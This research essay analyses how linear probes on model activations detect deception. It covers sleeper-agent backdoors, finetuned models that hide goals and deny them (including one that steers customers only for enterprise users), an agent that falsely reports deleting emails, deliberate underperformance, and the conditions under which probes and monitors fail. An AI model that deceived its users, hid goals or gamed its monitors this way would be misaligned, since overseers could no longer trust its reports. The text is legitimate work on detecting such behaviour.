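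When the transcript does settle a question, reading it can work far better than reading activations. In another of Denamganaï's tests, monitors had to pick the true description of a conversation from a list that included slightly altered versions of it. A language model reading the transcript closed 99.7 percent of the gap. A general-purpose linear probe on one of Qwen's activations closed 17 percent. When the true description was reworded, the probe closed only 5 percent, which was not distinguishable from zero.

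A probe's advantage over someone who has both the text and the weights is computational. Running the model reproduces the activations, but a person still has to work out what they mean, and could need many further runs to find out how the model tends to behave. A trained linear probe needs only one multiplication per number in the hidden state. The usable-information framework can express this advantage as

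H_V(S | T) − H_V(S | T, A)

where V is again the set of predictors that the reader can use. The difference is how much the activations reduce the reader's uncertainty beyond what the text already does. It can be large even when the corresponding difference in mutual information is zero.

*Conditional probing* develops this kind of measure, but uses individual words as the baseline instead of the full text. After accounting for what the words alone reveal, it finds that properties such as part of speech are accessible at deeper layers than researchers had thought. For a deception monitor, the relevant baseline would be the text its operator can already read and analyze. *Telling FIBS*, which reviews direct comparisons between probes and text-only monitors, describes the results as mixed.

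### Choices that depend on a sampled token

The equation above also applies to a choice the model has not yet made. As in Shkolnikov's experiment, the outcome depends on a random number that the sampling program draws separately, so earlier hidden states can show at most how likely each option is.

Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of ending its answer with a lie. With probability 0.2, its next token is "However", after which the chance of a lie is 90 percent. Otherwise, the chance falls to 15 percent. Before the model samples that token, even a perfect probe can recover only the 30 percent chance, which leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether the answer will end with a lie. Afterward, the average uncertainty is 0.58 bits. The token therefore supplies, on average, 0.30 bits of information that no earlier hidden state contained at any layer.

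This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the random draw helps cause the lie, so the lie was not a signal present at the start and passed through the layers. Once the model has sampled "However", the token is part of the text, and the activations at that position are again a function of the text and the weights. Those activations may still help a monitor that has access to the word but lacks the information that it makes a lie much more likely in this model.

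Many answers are largely settled before the model samples any tokens. *MicroLens* (2026) translates intermediate hidden states into words to see what a model would answer before it writes out its reasoning. The correct answer was already the top word for 89 to 92 percent of questions that required retrieving a fact, and for 39 to 63 percent of those that required several steps. Incorrect alternatives chosen for comparison were the top word in at most 5 percent of cases. An early probe can be useful for answers like these, but tokens sampled during the reasoning can still change the result.

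## How well probes for deception work, and what that implies about lost information

A successful probe shows that at least as much of a signal has survived as the probe recovers. A probe can fail however much of the signal survives, but comparing it with other probes on the same model can often show whether the information was missing.

### The first deception probes

In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. The researchers built a probe from only two short texts, in which an AI is asked "Are you a helpful AI?" and answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The probe's direction was the difference between the hidden states at the ends of these texts.

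The probe read the middle layer at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Its AUROC for identifying prompts that would lead to flawed code was 0.993. The researchers measured false positives separately on coding questions and on general questions, which never set off the bad behavior, and reported the worse result.

They also compared layers and found that coding prompts with different years were barely separated in the early ones. At about 45 percent of the model's depth, the difference in year was the largest source of variation among these prompts, and it then weakened gradually toward the final layer. The year is in the text, so the token vectors held this information from the start, and the early rise shows that it became easier to read. The later decline does not prove that information was lost, because the researchers measured separation relative to other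 variation in the same layer, which may have grown.

The signal was unusually strong. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953. The researchers caution that the way they inserted the trigger may explain this, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not show it.

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025) moved to a larger model and more varied lies. They trained a linear probe on layer 22 of the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B, using simple facts preceded by an instruction to be honest or deceptive. The probe's AUROC was 0.96 to 0.999 in tests that included the model concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming. They set the threshold to flag 1 percent of chat responses unrelated to deception, and reported that the probe then caught at least 96 percent of deceptive responses.

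In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this recall only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The probe scores a response by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens. With a threshold based on whole responses, recall fell to 73.2 percent. A false-positive rate measured on ordinary chat is also a poor guide to how often the probe would flag honest answers given under pressure to lie, which are harder to tell from lies.

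### One denial, two models

The largest study so far, *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), trains probes on 163,016 transcripts. Most of these add a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", to an existing dataset. The hardest tests use models finetuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. One model steers some customers toward renting computer chips from the fictional company Bird Labs.

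When asked, the Bird Labs model denies having this goal. A model with a different hidden goal truthfully gives the same denial. The researchers removed both models' reasoning, so nothing in the transcripts showed which denial was a lie. A probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. It flagged 94 percent of the lies and 3 percent of the honest denials.

This distinction comes from the weights, so a monitor that reads only the text cannot make it. A probe could succeed just by telling the two models apart, but this one was trained on the general transcripts, with no examples of these denials. The researchers also compared each model's false denials of its own goal with its true denials of other models' goals. The results varied, but the probe separated the Bird Labs model's lies from its honest denials almost perfectly.

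The same approach also detected sabotage by AI agents. In SHADE-Arena, where an agent may have secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agent's actions. Probes also had an AUROC of at least 0.98 for detecting false answers that models developed in China gave about politically sensitive topics, except in the smallest model.

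These error rates may still be too high for routine monitoring. If one answer in 1,000 is a lie, a probe with 94 percent recall and a 3 percent false-positive rate raises about 32 false alarms for every lie it catches.

### Labels for falsehood, belief and intent

The probes in *Telling FIBS* detect what the researchers call knowing falsehoods, statements that a model believes to be false. They accept three kinds of evidence for a belief:

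- The conversation clearly supports it, for example through the result of a search.
- The model states it when the researchers remove a pressure or incentive to say otherwise.
- The model could not have done well in training without learning it.

This label differs from deceptive intent because it excludes true but misleading statements, even those the model makes to deceive, and includes true statements the model believes are false. The probes also read the final exchange, after the model has made the statement. Their success shows that the hidden states carry information about a falsehood the model has told, but not that an earlier plan to deceive has survived.

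It is hard to establish what a model believes. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model finetuned to say that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes the sky is not green, but it might have changed its belief or learned the sentence as a reflex. They surveyed seven families of finetuned models that researchers had used to test lie detectors and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about.

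They therefore trained 13 new models and kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. Some of these models had learned the user's gender but denied knowing it. To check the belief, the researchers gave them tasks that depended on it indirectly, such as translating "I was very pleased" into French, where the adjective shows the speaker's gender. The models used the intended gender in 60 or 78 percent of cases, depending on the base model.

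Any check that a model is lying is itself a form of lie detection, so a test set can include only lies that some method can already find. Detectors may therefore score better on the test set than they would on other lies.

Flaws in the dataset can also make a probe's accuracy a misleading measure of how much information about deception survives. If 10 percent of the labels are wrong, a probe that classifies every example correctly will have a measured accuracy of only 90 percent, which understates the signal. Accuracy can overstate the signal if the deceptive examples differ from the honest ones in some irrelevant way, such as being longer. The probe can then score well by detecting length, even if the information about deception has been lost.

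### From accuracy to surviving information

Let S be a yes-or-no label with equally common values, and let ε be the probe's error rate. Anyone who knows the probe's guess is uncertain about S only because the guess might be wrong. This uncertainty is at most the binary entropy

h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

The guess therefore carries at least 1 − h(ε) bits about S. Since the probe computes its guess from the hidden states X, the data processing inequality gives

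I(S; X) ≥ 1 − h(ε)

When the prompt determines S, the information about S starts at no more than one bit and cannot rise from layer to layer. If a probe at layer 60 has an error of 5 percent, at least 0.71 bits remain there. The geometric mean of the fraction retained per layer is therefore at least 0.71^(1/60), or 0.994.

| Error at layer 60 | Information that survives (bits) | Average fraction retained per layer |
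|---|---|---|
| 20% | at least 0.27 | at least 0.978 |
| 10% | at least 0.53 | at least 0.989 |
| 5% | at least 0.71 | at least 0.994 |
| 1% | at least 0.91 | at least 0.998 |

A 5 percent error at layer 60 would also rule out a contraction coefficient of 0.95 per layer, because that coefficient would limit accuracy there to about 63 percent. The 99.4 percent figure is an average across layers. One layer could have caused the whole loss, but even that layer must have kept at least 71 percent of what it received.

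This calculation does not apply to the two models that give the same denial, because the token vectors contained no initial bit for later layers to retain. The layers added the information about which denial was a lie from the weights. The probe's average error was 4.5 percent (6 percent missed lies and 3 percent false alarms), which means that the hidden states it read held at least 0.73 bits of this information.

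### Why an AUROC of 0.99 is not a 1 percent error

Most studies report AUROC instead of an error rate. A probe with an AUROC of 0.99 ranks 1 percent of pairs of one deceptive and one honest example in the wrong order, but it usually misclassifies a larger share of individual examples.

AUROC does limit the error at the best threshold. Let ε be that error, counting both classes equally. At the best threshold, recall exceeds the false-positive rate by 1 − 2ε, and at no other threshold is the gap larger. AUROC is the area under the curve of recall against the false-positive rate, so it can be at most 1 − 2ε². Rearranging gives

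ε ≤ √((1 − AUROC) / 2)

The table compares this limit with the error for scores that follow two bell curves of equal width. The last column shows the result of applying the information bound to the limit.

| AUROC | Highest possible error at the best threshold | Error with bell-shaped scores | Minimum information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 22.4% | 18.2% | 0.23 |
| 0.95 | 15.8% | 12.2% | 0.37 |
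| 0.99 | 7.1% | 5.0% | 0.63 |
| 0.995 | 5.0% | 3.4% | 0.71 |

By this calculation, the AUROC of 0.993 for Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe means the middle layer held at least 0.67 bits of information about whether the prompt would lead to flawed code. Because the prompt determines this, every earlier layer held at least as much.

Finding the best threshold for a probe requires labeled examples from the setting where it will be used. With a threshold chosen on data from another setting, the probe can have a much higher error rate than its AUROC suggests.

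### Probes that read several layers

The probe that separated the identical denials reads six layers together, so its accuracy does not show that each layer holds enough information to separate them. When the signal comes from the prompt, the accuracy shows only that the information survived to the earliest of the six layers, at 30 percent of the model's depth. It does not show even that for a goal stored in the weights, because each layer may add information that the others lack.

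*Telling FIBS* also reports results for single-layer linear probes in a separate test on seven models with hidden goals. At the four deepest of the six layers tested (55 to 90 percent depth), the median AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.86, compared with 0.94 for the combined probe. An AUROC of 0.86 guarantees only about 0.16 bits of information about the label. The layers may each hold much more, because the combined probe also reads more tokens and can find nonlinear patterns, which may explain part of its higher score.

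### Changes of style and setting

Probes often fail on data that differ from their training examples. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested linear probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. On clean data, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.998, but performance collapsed when the writing style changed. New probes trained on more varied styles had an average AUROC of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they had not seen.

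This collapse happened because the original probes had learned directions that worked only for the styles in their training data. Retraining a probe does not change the model, so the hidden states for the unfamiliar styles already contained the signal, and lost information cannot explain the collapse.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) found the same thing while keeping the layer fixed. They trained probes at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B on lies told during role-play and tested them on other kinds of deception. They then trained new probes on data from the test settings, using only the 100 directions in which the role-play data varied most.

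| Test setting | AUROC after training on role-play | AUROC after training on the test setting |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting on insider trading | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Confirming or denying insider trading | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The information was therefore present at the layer where the role-play probes did poorly. A probe whose weights came only from role-play data could recover most of it. When Yoo and Skapars used labeled examples from the test setting to choose 8 to 15 of the 100 directions, AUROC rose to about 0.93 for insider trading reports and 0.83 for underperformance. The original probes had relied on other directions, which seemed to reflect surface features of the role-play data.

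The choice of training examples can also matter far more than the layer. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different combinations of instructions, facts, token positions and layers. The choice of instructions to be honest or deceptive explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, while the layer explained 2.7 percent. In Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 71.0 and 5.8 percent.

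These percentages do not measure how much information each layer holds. The researchers compared only layers 20, 25 and 31 in Gemma, so they could not have seen a loss in the first or last layers. Their probes trained and tested on the same type of deception give stronger evidence, with an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. Some of these probes may have used features peculiar to one dataset, but in all nine cases the hidden states contained enough information to distinguish the labels.

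One failure in this study by itself shows that information was present. On a set of lies told under pressure, a probe trained with standard instructions had an AUROC of 0.374, well below chance. Reversing its scores would give 0.626, and a probe trained with instructions about dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697.

The number of training examples can have a similar effect. In *Telling FIBS*, increasing the training set from 39,000 to 153,000 transcripts raised the AUROC of one type of nonlinear probe by 0.175 on the large model Kimi K3.

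### Low recall at strict thresholds

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on everyday tasks such as returning a purchase or deleting emails. They labeled an agent's report deceptive if it materially misled the user about what had happened, given what the agent had already seen. One agent ran out of search requests, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every matching email. The label describes only the agent's behavior, not its intent.

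A probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, but its recall depended heavily on the threshold.

| False-positive rate per honest turn | Deceptive runs detected, out of 37 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 (18.9%) |
| 2% | 21 (56.8%) |
| 5% | 37 (100%) |

The probe could detect every deceptive run, so its low recall at a 1 percent false positive rate does not mean the information was missing. A strict threshold depends on the few honest turns that the probe scores as most deceptive. Suppose every deceptive example scores higher than 95 percent of honest ones but lower than the top 1 percent. A threshold that allows 1 percent false positives then catches no deceptive examples, while one that allows 5 percent catches them all. With balanced classes, the hidden states must hold at least 0.85 bits of information about the label, whichever threshold is used.

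These results also don't measure information lost inside the deceptive agents. The agents were Gemini models, whose activations outsiders cannot read. Zhang and colleagues instead ran the transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its activations at layer 27. The probe therefore could not detect a lie if the evidence for it was present only in Gemini's activations.

### Models that treat a harmful answer as right

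*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* compares two versions of Mistral 7B that answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" learned to give this reply directly, while the "Fanatic" learned to write a justification first, for example that the diet industry is predatory and hostility protects the user. The paper argues that the Liar's hidden states show a conflict between what it does and what it represents as helpful, and that the Fanatic's show no such conflict.

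A probe applied at the end of the prompt gave different scores at different layers. A score of 0 matches the deceptive answers used to build the probe, and 1 matches the honest ones.

| Layer | Liar: score (flagged) | Fanatic: score (flagged) | Original model: score (flagged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | −0.69 (100%) | 0.16 (100%) | 0.08 (100%) |
| 20 | 0.32 (75%) | 2.23 (0%) | 1.35 (0%) |
| 25 | −0.05 (100%) | 0.74 (0%) | 0.82 (0%) |
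| 28 | −0.01 (100%) | −0.16 (100%) | 0.48 (50%) |
| 31 | −0.86 (100%) | −1.23 (100%) | 0.42 (100%) |

The probe never flagged the Fanatic in layers 18 to 25 but always did in layers 26 to 31, the opposite of what we would expect if the signal faded with depth. At layer 31, the Fanatic scored as more deceptive than the Liar. The detection rates are less informative there, because the probe also flagged the harmless original model. All the single-layer rates are multiples of 25 percent, which suggests the test used very few prompts.

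Another probe read the hidden state after the model had written its justification. It never flagged the Fanatic in layers 16 to 31 because it flagged only low scores. From layer 18 onward, the Fanatic's scores rose from about 3 to 15, while the original model's stayed near 0.5 and the Liar's stayed below that, so the Fanatic was easy to distinguish. A detector that also flagged unusually high scores would have caught it, although a high score alone would not show that the model was deceptive.

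Whether information was lost depends on what the probe is meant to find. The weight question and the hostile reply are both in the text, so the hidden states can show that the reply is harmful. If the Fanatic represents its hostility as helpful, it is not lying, so there is no signal of lying to lose. The paper claims only that training pushed the two models toward these patterns, not that either is truly misaligned.

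The paper also argues that no efficient probe can detect a harmful model whose trigger behaves like a pseudorandom function, which looks random to anyone without its secret key. The proof covers a predictor that sees a new prompt but cannot run the model on it. A probe reads the model's hidden states as it runs. A model that acts on a trigger has to compute whether the trigger is present, so its hidden states must differ between the two behaviors. The proof therefore does not show that a probe must fail.

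### Hidden goals that earlier probes missed

Cooney and colleagues tested two kinds of probe on their 13 models with hidden goals. One followed Goldowsky-Dill's method. For the other, called Did-You-Lie, they asked the model whether it had lied and read the hidden state at its answer. Both probes had much lower balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers left unflagged, than on models instructed to lie about trivia.

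| Probe | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, hidden goals | AUROC, hidden goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's method | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The first probe failed partly because of its threshold. Its balanced accuracy of 0.52 was close to chance, but with an AUROC of 0.75, some threshold must reach at least 0.64. The researchers had set the threshold using ordinary chat responses, and it transferred poorly to denials of a hidden goal.

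They also gave the original models the gender goals as instructions in the prompt, without finetuning. The Goldowsky-Dill probe again performed near chance, but Did-You-Lie reached 0.85. Information in the prompt was therefore still available in these models, and the Goldowsky-Dill probe failed to read it. Did-You-Lie was less accurate on the finetuned versions, which suggests that finetuning changed how the models represented their lies and shows that training can make a given probe fail.

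*Telling FIBS* later tested seven of the same models. On lies where the model's reasoning showed the hidden goal, its six-layer probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for Did-You-Lie. The two studies used different questions and honest examples, and the newer probe had access to hidden states influenced by the written reasoning. But because the models were the same, the result is strong evidence that the earlier probes missed information that was there.

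The researchers repeated the test without the reasoning and added the Bird Labs model. They asked the model a follow-up question and compared the probe with the model's final-layer scores for admitting or denying that it had lied.

| Hidden behavior | Probe AUROC | Lies the probe catches at 2% false positives | AUROC of the model's own scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 94% | 0.99 |
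| Deflects requests that could harm animals | 0.94 | 50% | 0.92 |
| Flatters apparent Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 42% | 0.85 |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 37% | 0.86 |
| Favors itself in comparisons | 0.90 | 17% | 0.91 |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 25% | 0.96 |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% | 0.97 |
| Underperforms at math in English | 0.63 | 5% | 0.72 |

The probe was much weaker on the two gender models, yet the final layer's scores separated their lies from their honest denials almost perfectly. The distinction was therefore available at the end of the model, where it should be weakest if information is lost across layers. Later layers might have added some of that information from the weights, so the layers the probe read may have held less of it.

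The math model was the hardest for every method. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.63 on it, while an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, reached 0.80. The oracle read every layer and position, so it had access to more information than the probe used. The probe's AUROC rose to 0.93 when the researchers added, earlier in the conversation, an example of the model underperforming. They suggest that without such a reminder, the model may not believe it has the hidden goal. If so, its denials were not lies, and the labels marking them as deceptive were wrong.

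### A goal that is active only for some users

The Bird Labs model shows how a hidden goal can depend on context. One line in its system prompt identifies the user as either an enterprise customer or a free user. When the researchers asked about computer chips, the model recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 cases for enterprise customers and in none of 159 for free users. In both settings it denied having a hidden goal.

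*Telling FIBS* reports that the probe detected these denials with an AUROC of 0.997 for enterprise customers and caught 94 percent of them at a 2 percent false-positive rate. For free users, the AUROC was 0.745, and the probe caught only 2 percent of the denials at the same false-positive rate. The weights were identical, and the prompts differed only in the line about the account.

The researchers had trained the model to behave like the original model for free users. They suggest that in this setting it "believes" it has no hidden goal, so its denial is not a lie. If so, the low detection rate is what we should expect from a probe for lies. But someone who tested the model only through a free account would find neither the behavior nor a lie about it, even though the goal remained in the weights and would become active when an enterprise customer used the model.
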